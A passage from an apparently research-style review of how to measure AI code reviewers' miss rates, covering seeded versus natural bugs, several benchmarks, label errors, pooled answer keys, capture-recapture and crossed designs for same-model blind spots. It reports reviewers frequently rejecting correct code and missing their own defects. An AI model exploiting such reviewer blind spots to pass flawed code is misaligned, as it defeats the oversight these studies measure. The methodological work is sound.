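Testers can also check the scorer by giving it false findings. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, the researchers wrote 12, some of which attributed the correct file's behavior to the buggy file. The scorer rejected all 12, but the researchers acknowledged that, with so few trials, it could still accept up to about a quarter of such findings.

### RTLReviewBench: real bugs and mutants in the same designs

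RTLReviewBench, which Mahmud published in November 2026, provides the most direct evidence on whether seeded bugs predict natural ones. It has 114 pairs of modules in the hardware language Verilog, each with one correct and one buggy version. In 97 pairs, the bug is a real failure by Qwen2.5-Coder, a line of open-weight coding models. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand. Mahmud ran every module in a simulator and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its tests and the buggy one failed. Each of the 12 reviewers saw the specification and one module at a time, and could not run the code.

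Eleven of the 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, and Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3%. False rejections were far more common, with 325 across all reviewers compared with 59 misses. Individual reviewers rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct modules.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant of the same correct module, so the reviewers judged a real bug and a mechanical one in the same design:

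| Reviewers | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 (21.4%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| The other 11 | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |

Ten of the 12 reviewers missed more real bugs than mutants. Llama accounts for about a third of the missed real bugs, but the other 11 reviewers also missed almost four times as many real bugs as mutants. The difference is statistically significant in Mahmud's test, but that test treats the 504 verdicts as independent. They come from only 42 designs, so a few difficult bugs could account for much of the gap.

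Mahmud suggested that a mutant changes one visible detail, whereas a model's mistake is part of code that the model wrote to look right. Another possibility is that the correct versions, which come from a public benchmark, were in the reviewers' training data. A mutant differs from the correct version in only one place, so a reviewer that had memorized the original could notice the change without understanding the design.

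The choice of edits also affects the result. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved swapping the two results of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed 5% of these mutants, but none of those with swapped logical operators. A team could therefore halve or double the miss rate on its benchmark by changing the mix of mutants.

Mahmud also tried to improve the reviewers. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the logic before giving its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, because it rejected far fewer correct modules. But its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict didn't help the three models Mahmud tested, because all five verdicts agreed on 93–94% of the modules.

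This benchmark can't show whether models overlook their own errors, because no Qwen model reviewed the Qwen failures. Qwen2.5-Coder is also an older model line, and a stronger author's mistakes may be harder to find. The gap between the 5.6% and 1.8% miss rates is good evidence that these mutants were easier to catch than one author's real errors, but it doesn't justify multiplying every miss rate on mutants by three.

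Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap with five models. The best model's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.847 on small mechanical edits and 0.066 on pull requests from real projects. But the typical real pull request changed 117 lines, while the typical synthetic one changed 5. The real ones were also labeled automatically from the lines that a bug fix changed, and some of those lines may have had no bug. The comparison shows that large, messy changes are hard to review, but it can't isolate the effect of planting the bug.

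### When the labels are wrong

RTLReviewBench originally had 120 pairs. Mahmud removed six after finding that their "buggy" modules had no logic error and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. One failed because the simulator didn't register an event at the very start of the run, and all 12 reviewers had correctly approved it. The six pairs were 5% of the benchmark but accounted for 59 of its 118 apparent misses.

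Three of the six came from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training. Before the correction, most reviewers seemed to miss 30–50% of that version's bugs, which looked like a shared blind spot for one author's errors. After the correction, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none.

Label errors are particularly harmful in a study of correlated misses because good reviewers all "miss" the same mislabeled programs. Suppose two reviewers each miss three of 114 real defects, with no overlap. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between their misses, is about −0.03. If the benchmark also includes six correct programs labeled as buggy, and both reviewers rightly approve them, those approvals count as shared misses. Phi rises to 0.64, and the reviewers wrongly appear to be strongly dependent.

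Errors can also affect the controls. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. They used more than 700 tasks from three public benchmarks, with one correct and one buggy program for each task. Some of the buggy programs had planted faults. For the MBPP benchmark, Jin and Chen made these programs by joining buggy code from an existing collection to the rest of the correct solution.

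In one study, models often rejected correct code, especially when the prompt required them to explain a rejection and propose a fix. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2% with this longer prompt, while its miss rate fell from 2.4% to zero.

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the study with six newer models and checked the labels. The test code for MBPP defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The benchmark's 533 pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so one faulty "correct" program could count against a reviewer several times. More than half of the distinct buggy programs in MBPP didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors that the prompt told reviewers to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them matched a correct solution.

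Farrag removed the questionable programs and then looked for inputs on which those still labeled correct gave wrong answers. This exposed defects in 79 of 424 programs. In many cases a reviewer had already identified the defect, but the benchmark had marked the reviewer wrong for rejecting the program.

| Results | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, with explanation and fix | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with explanation and fix |
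|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Same models, after the label audit | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Same models, after the search for counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The audited results also include Java programs and use a different method of averaging, so the label corrections don't explain the whole drop between the second row and the third. The final false rejection rates may also be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected, and some that every reviewer approved may have undiscovered defects. As Jin and Chen found, asking for an explanation and a fix led to more false rejections, but the increase was about 2 percentage points with the corrected labels, not 19.

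### Too few misses to study dependence

A miss rate of 1% on short programs is good for users, but it leaves researchers few misses to compare when they want to know whether two models miss the same defects. Farrag's audited set had 612 buggy programs, so a typical reviewer missed about six.

If two reviewers each miss six of 612 defects independently, the expected number of joint misses is 0.06. The ratio of observed to expected joint misses is 0 if there are none and 17 if there is one. A single program, which might be mislabeled, therefore determines whether the reviewers look independent or strongly dependent.

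Own-error excess is just as hard to measure. Suppose a model misses 1% of other models' defects and 2% of its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 2,300 defects of each kind. If harder defects raised the rates to 30% and 60%, about 40 of each would be enough, even though the model would still miss its own defects twice as often as others'.

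Researchers could therefore use harder defects, but they need to choose them without using the results of the reviewers they want to compare. Mahmud assembled a harder set of 22 pairs that at least half of the reviewers had got wrong. As Mahmud noted, this set is useful for testing future models but gives a biased estimate for the 12 models whose results were used to select it. Picking defects that several reviewers missed would also make those reviewers' misses look more correlated than they are.

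### Does seeding sample what the author fails to see?

The main objection to seeding is that someone has to think of a bug before planting it, while an author model's natural defects include unintended ones. Larger benchmarks and cleaner labels don't solve this problem, because they still leave out the defects that testers never imagined. McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between inserted bugs and natural errors as a key limitation of their work.

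A planted bug can still expose a blind spot if the tester happens to know where to look. In Zietsman's experiment with specialist rules, Claude missed a planted error about aircraft fuel reserves in every run because it had the rule wrong. This shows that the blind spot exists, but not how often Claude makes that error as an author or how many other blind spots there are.

The objection is strongest against using the overall miss rate on a seeded benchmark as the conditional miss rate for a particular author. The conditional miss rate is a weighted average over types of defect:

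m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Here m₁ is the reviewer's miss rate for the first type of defect, and w₁ is that type's share of the author's defects. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of wrong operators and misread requirements, and the reviewer misses 2% of the wrong operators and 60% of the misread requirements. The overall miss rate is 31%. If 80% of the author's real defects are misread requirements and the rest are wrong operators, the conditional miss rate is 48%.

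Seeding can estimate the miss rate for each type of defect if the planted examples are about as hard to notice as natural ones. It can't provide the weights, which have to come from the author's own defects, or any information about types of defect that nobody has thought of.

Testers who seed defects know how many they planted, so they can count the ones a reviewer misses. If they plant 50 and the reviewer finds 40, it missed 10. Collections of defects from real projects, by contrast, include only the ones that somebody eventually found.

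Seeding also lets a team test for rare but very harmful defects, such as a tool in the astrophysics pipeline that invents its results. If one change in 10,000 had this defect, a team would have to go through about 600,000 changes to collect 60 examples. The pipeline's developers planted 14 instead, and none got through. Automated checks stopped eight of them, so the reviewer had to catch only six. Catching all six is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 39%, so a team that cares about one type of defect should plant many more examples of it.

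The objection about sampling matters less when the defect can be described in advance. A bank, for example, can seed missing permission checks to test whether its reviewer notices them. A high miss rate on obvious examples would be reason enough not to rely on the reviewer, however rarely the author makes the mistake. A low miss rate is weaker evidence, because natural examples could be harder to spot.

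### Bugs planted by the author model

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert subtle bugs that resemble natural errors. An organization could have the author model plant the bugs, which might at least put them in that model's own style, but they may still not be representative of the errors it makes naturally.

A model that plants a bug has to know what the correct code would be. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, several coding agents wrongly assumed that the smallest circle around three points always passes through all of them. If a tester asked such an agent to write a correct program and then add a bug, the "correct" program would already contain the circle error, and the planted bug would be a different one. A model therefore can't deliberately plant the errors that matter most for same-model review.

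Planted bugs might make same-model review look better than it is. A model that produces an off-by-one error when asked for a subtle bug may also check for such errors when asked to review. It would then miss few of the bugs it planted but could still miss many of its own natural defects.

It is better to ask the author model for code without mentioning bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), a study of artificial bugs for training and testing coding agents, distinguishes between telling a model to insert a bug and asking it to reimplement existing code, where any errors are accidental. Its own method learns from real bug fixes and reverses them to create new bugs. The researchers argue that this reflects real development better than either prompt, but the resulting bugs resemble those in past projects, and not necessarily those a particular author model makes.

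Errors that the author model makes by accident are the most useful of these for measuring a conditional miss rate. The original code's tests can serve as the oracle, and every rewrite that fails them contains an error that the model made while trying to be correct. By the definition used here, that error is a natural defect, not a seeded one. The drawback is that a good author model makes few errors. If 5% of its rewrites are wrong, collecting 100 defects takes about 2,000 rewrites, and that number grows as the model improves.

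## Real defects as test material

Natural defects come from two main sources. Testers can give the author model tasks with tests it can't see and keep the code that fails. They can also take a bug found in a real project and trace it back to the change that introduced it. Neither source yields every defect, and the defects left out may be harder or easier for a reviewer to catch than those in the sample.

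### Failures on hidden tests

Testers choose tasks that resemble the organization's own work and let the author model solve them with its usual tools and instructions. They discard any solution that the project's ordinary checks would stop before review, then run the hidden tests on the rest. Solutions that fail become the defective changes, and those that pass become the controls. The reviewer model judges both kinds without access to the hidden tests. Because the testers know which model wrote the code, they can calculate the reviewer's miss rate conditional on that author.

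A hidden test suite exposes only the defects that its tests cover. Suppose the tests expose 80% of the author's defects, and the reviewer misses 20% of those but 60% of the others. The measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate is 28%. The measured rate will usually be too low if reviewers overlook the same inputs as the test writers. It can be too high if the tests miss defects that a careful reader sees easily, such as a password written to a log file.

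Defects that the tests don't cover also inflate the false rejection rate, as Farrag's search for counterexamples showed, while tests that are stricter than the requirement inflate the miss rate.

The number of failures can also overstate how many different mistakes a test set contains. If an author model fails each of ten tasks ten times, it produces 100 defective solutions but perhaps only ten different mistakes. With public tasks, models may also have memorized the solutions. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks from GitHub, which went out of use in February 2026 because leading models could reproduce its official solutions word for word from their training data. An author model that has memorized a solution will make few natural errors on that task, and a reviewer that has memorized it has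 an unfair advantage.

### Tracing a fix back to its cause

A project's history contains defects that no test caught at the time. To find them, testers start from a bug fix, a revert or a vulnerability report. They run *git blame* on the lines the fix changed. This command shows which earlier edit last touched each line, which helps testers find the pull request that introduced the defect. They then give the reviewer that pull request as it was before anyone knew about the defect.

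In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) applied this method to SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 bug reports and other issues from Python projects with the patches that resolved them. They kept an issue only if they could trace it to exactly one pull request and a language model judged that a reviewer could have detected the problem. This left 584 defects, 174 of which come from SWE-bench Verified.

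Both filters probably make the benchmark easier than real review. The first removes defects caused by the combined effect of several pull requests. It may also remove many omissions, because the fix for a forgotten check often only adds lines, so there is nothing to trace with git blame. The second may remove some defects that a human reviewer could have caught, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledged in the revised version.

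Even so, the best systems found only about a third of the 174 defects. In the original version of the study, GPT-5.2 found 27.0% in a single pass and 32.8% when it revised its own review. In the revised version, which averaged the verdicts of three judge models, the rate with self-revision was 33.0%. The original version reported that self-revision made the comments less useful, but the revised version reported that it made them more useful for all four models tested. The detection rate therefore seems much more stable than the usefulness rate, though it also depends on a judge model. One judge model agreed with the majority of three developers on 71.7% of a sample of 60 comments.

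A project's history leaves out defects that nobody has reported. Reverts mostly reveal errors that cause trouble soon after the merge, and bug reports reveal errors that users notice. If a program slightly miscalculates a figure that few people read, the defect may never enter the record, and researchers can't use the record to measure how often a reviewer would miss such errors.

History also leaves out the defects that the original review caught. Suppose a reviewer model checks 100 defective changes before they merge and misses 30. Anyone who later traces bugs in the merged code can find only those 30, so the reviewer appears to miss everything. Running it again on the same 30 changes would still give far too high a miss rate, because the sample consists of its own past failures. A different reviewer with the same weaknesses would also look worse than it is. An organization measuring its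 current reviewer should therefore save changes before the review, including those the reviewer sends back.

### SecPRBench: vulnerabilities with repaired companions

Tracing a defect with git blame alone often identifies the wrong change. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, addressed this by running the code. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, covers vulnerabilities that nine projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite, fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI agent proposed the change that had introduced each vulnerability. The researchers then looked for an input that triggered the vulnerability after that change, but not before it or after the repair. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed such mechanical checks, and people judged the other 48 from the code and other evidence.

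Each vulnerable change has a second version that includes the later repair. Eight models reviewed both versions with access to the rest of the project's code. A model got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it had explained the cause of the vulnerability. Recall, the share of the 265 vulnerabilities that a model explained, ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6.

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give the share of vulnerable changes that a model would approve, because in 68% of the misses the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. The table separates these outcomes for five of the eight models.

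| Reviewer model | Explained the vulnerability | Reported only other problems | Reported nothing | Reported something on the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 20.0% | 1.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 18.5% | 5.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 23.8% | 2.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 28.7% | 15.5% | 59.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 75.8% |

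If any reported problem blocks a change, Opus would let through only 2.3% of the vulnerable changes, but it would also block 85.3% of the repaired ones. The 85.3% is not a false rejection rate, because a repaired change may contain other vulnerabilities and the prompt asked for every plausible problem. But a reviewer that flags nearly every change will block most vulnerable ones even when it misses the actual defect, so recall based on the explanation better measures whether the model identified the defect.

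The miss rate also depends strongly on the kind of vulnerability. On average, the models found 73.1% of memory-safety errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, but 51.5% of logic errors. They found 69.6% of vulnerabilities caused by code in one file and 38.5% of those involving five or more files. The overall recall therefore overstates how well the models would review code from an author model whose vulnerabilities are mostly logic errors.

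### Why a perfect bug finder would score badly on PROBE

*PROBE* measures how well coding agents find bugs in a whole project rather than in one change. Its researchers took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they were on 1 January 2025. They went through 13,254 later changes and identified 2,457 bugs that were already in the code on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They checked 100 of these bugs by hand and rejected 12, for instance because the bug had appeared after the starting date.

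Agents that searched an entire project in one session found less than 1% of the bugs. The researchers then divided the files into small groups and ran a separate session on each, which raised recall roughly tenfold. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8% of the bugs. These figures are weak evidence of the miss rate in code review, where the reviewer has far less new code to read, but they show the effect of an incomplete *answer key*, the list of defects that counts as correct.

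With the divided search, at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug in the key. Most of the unmatched reports were still correct. A panel of AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed 84% of a sample of them. One of the researchers graded some of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that neither found inconclusive.

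Even a perfect bug finder would have low precision by this standard, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months end. From the rate of fixes, the researchers estimated that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. A program that reported exactly those bugs would match only the 2,457 in the key, so its precision would be between 26% and 47%. So a team can't treat findings outside a historical key as false rejections. CR-Bench has the same problem, because it has one known defect per pull request. GPT-5.2's single-pass comments matched the known defect only 3.6% of the time, but the judge rated 83.6% of them useful.

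An incomplete key does less harm to recall. If the known defects were a random sample of all defects, the miss rate on them would on average match the miss rate on all defects, however many were missing from the key. Agents were no better at finding bugs that maintainers fixed early than bugs they fixed late. This result supports using the key to measure recall, because the bugs that maintainers will fix in later years may be about as hard to find as the known ones.

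Other results show that the key isn't a random sample of bugs. Missing code for a supported kind of input accounted for 18.0% of the bugs that maintainers fixed but only 7.7% of the agents' findings. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons accounted for 9.9% of the maintainers' bugs and 18.5% of the agents' findings. The agents would probably have had higher recall against a key with more arithmetic errors. Nobody knows which mixture is closer to the true one, because maintainers and agents each find only some of the bugs.

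### Who wrote the defective code

None of the three benchmarks measures how often a reviewer misses the defects of a particular AI author.

| Benchmark | Reviewer's task | Known defects | Who probably wrote them | Highest share found in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench, verified part | Review a pull request | 174 | People | About 33% |
| SecPRBench | Review a change for vulnerabilities | 265 | Mostly people | 78.1%, or 80.0% with a longer security review |
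| PROBE | Search a whole project | 2,457 | Mostly people | 20.8% |

SWE-bench appeared in 2023, before coding agents were in ordinary use, so people almost certainly wrote the defective changes in CR-Bench. All the bugs in PROBE were in the code by the start of 2025. Some developers already used AI assistants by then, but people probably wrote most of the bugs. Yang and colleagues did not report who wrote the vulnerable changes. Because vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years, people probably wrote most of these changes, but AI models could have written a few of the recent ones.

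There is little reason to expect a reviewer to miss human defects and a given model's defects at the same rate, because people and models make different errors. Almeida and colleagues found that human and AI programs failed on different inputs. A reviewer may also share a misconception with the author model that few human programmers have, or easily notice a human slip that the author model never makes. Testing on human defects can still identify a reviewer that is weak in general. If a reviewer misses two-thirds of the defects in CR-Bench, a team should not assume, without testing, that it does much better on AI-written code.

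Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them could yield a particular model's defects if a team recorded which model wrote each change, but many bugs take years to be found. PROBE estimates that 18 months of fixes cover only 26% to 34% of the bugs that maintainers will fix within ten years. A team may replace its author model several times before enough defects are found. Hidden tests are a faster source of defects from a recent model.

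### Answer keys built from reviewers' findings

Hidden tests and later bug reports establish defects without relying on what reviewers noticed. According to *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, however, most code review benchmarks use human review comments as their main answer key, although such comments are noisy and incomplete. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve on raw comments with AI-assisted annotation that experts checked. In October 2026, GitHub introduced a benchmark that *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as having "multi-source ground truth".

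It matters a great deal whether those sources include AI reviewers. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B read 1,000 changes with one defect each. A catches 700 defects, B catches 800, and together they catch 850. If testers pool the two lists to make the answer key, it omits the 150 defects that both reviewers miss.

| | All 1,000 defects | Pooled key of 850 defects |
|---|---|---|
| A's miss rate | 30% | 17.6% |
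| B's miss rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| Defects that both miss | 150 | 0 |
| Observed / expected joint misses | 2.5 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.49 | −0.12 |

The pooled key leaves out every defect that both reviewers missed. This makes both reviewers look better than they are and reverses the relation between their misses. In the extreme case, two reviewers that missed exactly the same defects would both have a recall of 100%, because the key would contain exactly what each of them found. A pooled key therefore can't measure shared misses among the reviewers that contributed to it.

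Yang and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be with real models, because their key comes from security records. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the 265 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 sol found four that GPT-6 sol missed. If the key had contained only what these two models found, GPT-6 sol's recall would have been 98% instead of 76%. A key pooled from all eight models' findings would have contained 242 vulnerabilities and omitted the 23 that every model missed. If the models' errors were independent, all eight would be expected to miss fewer than one vulnerability in common.

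AI can find some of those 23. Anthropic's Defending Code harness, which runs Claude Opus 5.5 through a longer security review, completed its review for 22 of them and found six. But a key pooled from the eight ordinary reviews would have omitted those six. Experts who only verify the findings on a pooled list can remove false ones, but they would have to search the code themselves to add defects that no reviewer reported.

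Pooling also favors reviewers that contributed to the key. The key includes all their confirmed findings, while a new reviewer that finds a real defect outside the key gets no credit and may lose points for a false alarm. Anyone who uses ReviewBench to compare GitHub's Copilot with other reviewers needs to know how many of the known defects came from Copilot. Testers can reduce the advantage by scoring each reviewer only on defects that others found. In the example, A's miss rate would then be 18.8%, which is fairer to new reviewers but still far below the true 30%.

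Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues based their main answer key on what developers did after a review. They analyzed more than 500,000 public pull requests and counted a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. To calculate a tool's recall, they took the issues fixed after the review and measured what share of them the tool had raised. If a tool points out two defects, the developer fixes both and nobody notices a third, the tool's recall is 100%. The measure is a sensible way to find out which comments developers value, but it doesn't count defects that both the tool and the developer overlook.

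They also used a second key, in which experts had listed 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Each time people reviewed the pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed. The key also lacked 41 concerns that at least three tools had raised, but it included six issues that none of 20 tools found, which a key pooled from those tools' findings would have lacked. The two keys ranked 11 tools similarly by precision, with a correlation of 0.69, but their rankings by recall did not reliably agree. The paper repeats the observation that vendors win the benchmarks they publish, and two of the researchers work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools compete in this market.

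### Estimating the defects that nobody found

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many defects are missing from a pooled list. The method comes from ecology, where biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. In the 1990s, software engineers began applying the same reasoning to inspections in which several people searched the same document or program separately.

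If one reviewer finds n₁ defects, a second finds n₂, and n₁₂ are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁·n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 defects, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the first one's defects. If it also found 60% of all defects, there are 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different defects, so about four remain undiscovered.

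The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first reviewer found it. Testers also have to remove false findings and match the two lists correctly. If they don't recognize that two comments describe the same defect, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

Dependence between the reviewers is harder to correct. Reviewers with positively correlated results find the same defects more often than chance predicts, which makes the estimate too low. On average, the formula gives roughly the true total divided by the ratio of observed to expected joint finds. Reviewers A and B find 700 and 800 of the 1,000 defects. If they were independent, they should find 560 defects in common, but they find 650. The formula then gives a total of 700 × 800 / 650, or about 862. That leaves about 12 defects beyond the 850 they found, when 150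 actually remain.

SecPRBench offers a way to test the method on real reviews, because the number of known vulnerabilities is fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues published enough detail to do the calculation for three pairs of closely related reviewers. In the table, Codex Security is OpenAI's security review tool.

| Pair of reviewers | Found by each | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Known total |
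|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 206 | 208 | 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, alone and in the Defending Code harness | 192 and 212 | 181 | 223 | 225 | 260 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, alone and in Codex Security | 148 and 126 | 117 | 157 | 159 | 265 |

The method's estimate is about two missed vulnerabilities each time, but the pair actually missed 59, 37 and 108. A team that relied on the estimate would conclude that its two reviewers had found nearly all the vulnerabilities.

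Less closely related models should give a better estimate, but their findings will still overlap too much if some defects are easier for every model. PROBE ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and compared nine of those runs with other models' results. The other models found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that none of the nine had found.

Data from PROBE also show that the estimated total number of bugs depends heavily on the choice of second reviewer. A run of Luna at medium effort reported 2,774 findings on average, and about 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another, so two runs would put the total at about 4,900. Using the maintainers as the second reviewer raises the estimate to about 36,000, because Luna found only 7.6% of their 2,457 bugs. The estimate of 4,900 is almost certainly too low, since two runs of one model have the same weaknesses.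 The estimate of 36,000 may be too high, because agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs. Some of the findings are also false, which affects both estimates.

With AI reviewers, capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a rough lower limit on the number of defects. If the estimate is well above the number found, many probably remain. If the two numbers are close, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or they may all be missing the same defects. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the pool, such as hidden tests or a thorough audit of randomly chosen approved changes.

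## Separating a shared blind spot from a weak reviewer or a hard bug

A model that misses 40% of the defects in its own code may be a weak reviewer that would miss 40% of the defects in anyone's code. The defects may also be so hard to notice that other reviewers would miss as many. Or the model may have a *shared blind spot*, meaning that whatever led it to make the error also keeps it from noticing the error in review. A stronger reviewer can catch what a weak one misses, and a different reviewer can catch errors in the author's blind spot, but defects that every available model finds hard require better tests or a human reviewer.

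Experiments in which models review only their own work can't separate a shared blind spot from a weak reviewer or a hard bug. *Broken by Default* (2026) used 89 AI-written programs in which an automatic theorem prover had confirmed security flaws, and asked the model that wrote each program to look for vulnerabilities. The models flagged 70 programs and missed 19 (21.3%). No other model reviewed the same programs in this test, so any of the three causes could explain the misses.

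Comparing several reviewers on one author's work keeps the difficulty equal for all of them, but the reviewers may still differ in strength. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers from several developers on work by Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and acknowledged that this doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one. Testing one reviewer on several authors keeps the reviewer's strength the same, but the defects in its own work may be harder to find than those in the other authors' work.

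### The crossed design

In a *crossed design*, every reviewer judges every author's defects. Three models that each write and review code give nine combinations, of which three are same-model reviews. All reviewers see the same code and the same prompt in a fresh session, without the author's name. Researchers can then fit a logistic model, which describes how several factors change the odds of a miss:

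log(p / (1 − p)) = λᵣ + hᵢ + δ·s

Here p is the probability that reviewer r misses defect i, and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a miss rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The reviewer effect λᵣ is high if the reviewer misses many defects of all kinds. The defect effect hᵢ is high if many reviewers miss that defect. The last term applies only to same-model review, because s is 1 if the reviewer wrote the defective code and 0 otherwise. The *own-error odds ratio*, e^δ, is the factor by which the odds of a miss rise when the reviewer is also the author. A ratio of 1 means no own-error excess.

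Comparing two reviewers on the same defect removes its difficulty from the calculation. Suppose models A and B both review a defect that A wrote. The log-odds of a miss are λ_A + h + δ for A and λ_B + h for B, where λ is each reviewer's general tendency to miss defects, h is the defect's difficulty, and δ is the added tendency to miss one's own errors. Subtracting B's log-odds from A's leaves λ_A − λ_B + δ. For a defect that B wrote, the same subtraction leaves λ_A − λ_B − δ. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the reviewers' general tendencies too, leaving 2δ.

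The reviewer effect reflects leniency as well as skill, because a lenient reviewer also misses many defects. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was strict when it checked the work of coding agents and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. But GPT-5.4 was more permissive on research tasks. Researchers should therefore estimate the reviewer effect on the kind of work they care about, and also have the same reviewers judge correct code.

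A reviewer's general weakness may also be enough to explain a high miss rate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents to judge finished code without telling them who wrote it, and the agents were right only 53% of the time. A reviewer that inaccurate would miss many of its own defects even if it had no special blind spot for them.

### A worked example

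Suppose models A and B review each other's defects and their own, with these miss rates:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defects in A's code** | 40% | 30% |
| **Defects in B's code** | 20% | 35% |

A misses its own defects twice as often as B's, which may be because A has a blind spot, because its defects are harder to catch, or both. A's odds of missing a defect are 0.67 for its own and 0.25 for B's, a ratio of about 2.7. B's odds are 0.54 for its own and 0.43 for A's, a ratio of about 1.3. If A's defects are harder, that raises A's ratio and lowers B's by the same factor. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root removes this effect and gives the own-error odds ratio, about 1.8.

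In the model, the rest of A's ratio comes from difficulty. The odds of a miss are about 1.5 times as high for A's defects as for B's, and multiplying this by the own-error factor of 1.8 gives A's ratio of about 2.7. Without the own-error term, A would miss about 27% of its own defects instead of 40%, and B would miss about 23% of its own instead of 35%.

With 100 defects from each author, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.2 to 2.8. This assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent among the defects of each author, which is unlikely if some defects are harder than others. In that case, researchers need to compare the verdicts defect by defect:

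| | Both miss | Only the author misses | Only the other model misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's 100 defects** | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| **B's 100 defects** | 15 | 20 | 5 | 60 |

These counts give the same four miss rates as before. Only defects that exactly one reviewer misses show which reviewer is likelier to miss a given defect. Among these, the author misses twice as many of A's defects as the other reviewer does, and four times as many of B's. The own-error odds ratio is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8. The 1.8 is lower because averaging over easy and hard defects pulls an odds ratio toward 1.

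An organization choosing a reviewer for A's code needs only the first row of miss rates. B misses 30% of A's defects and A misses 40%, so B is the better choice if their false rejection rates are similar. The own-error ratio doesn't affect this decision, so a model with a large own-error excess can still be the best available reviewer of its own code. For example, A would be the better reviewer of its own code if the only alternative missed 50% of A's defects.

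The ratio helps explain the result and predict miss rates for untested pairs. Suppose a third model, C, has been tested only on B's defects and missed 25% of them. Since the odds of a miss are about 1.5 times as high for A's defects as for B's, we would expect C to miss about 33% of A's defects. This assumes that C shares no blind spot with either author.

Two models are too few to show which of them has the excess. The own-error ratio is 1.8 if the effect is equal for both, but the same four miss rates could also arise if A had a ratio of about 3.4 and B had no excess. Estimating a separate ratio for each model takes at least three models.

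Even a large crossed design can't identify a blind spot that all its reviewers share. If every AI model has the misconception behind the circle error in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, every reviewer may miss the resulting defect. If they all do, the logistic model will classify the defect as hard. It was only shown to be hard for the AI models in the study, and a person or a well-chosen test might find it easily.

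### Own errors in medical image questions

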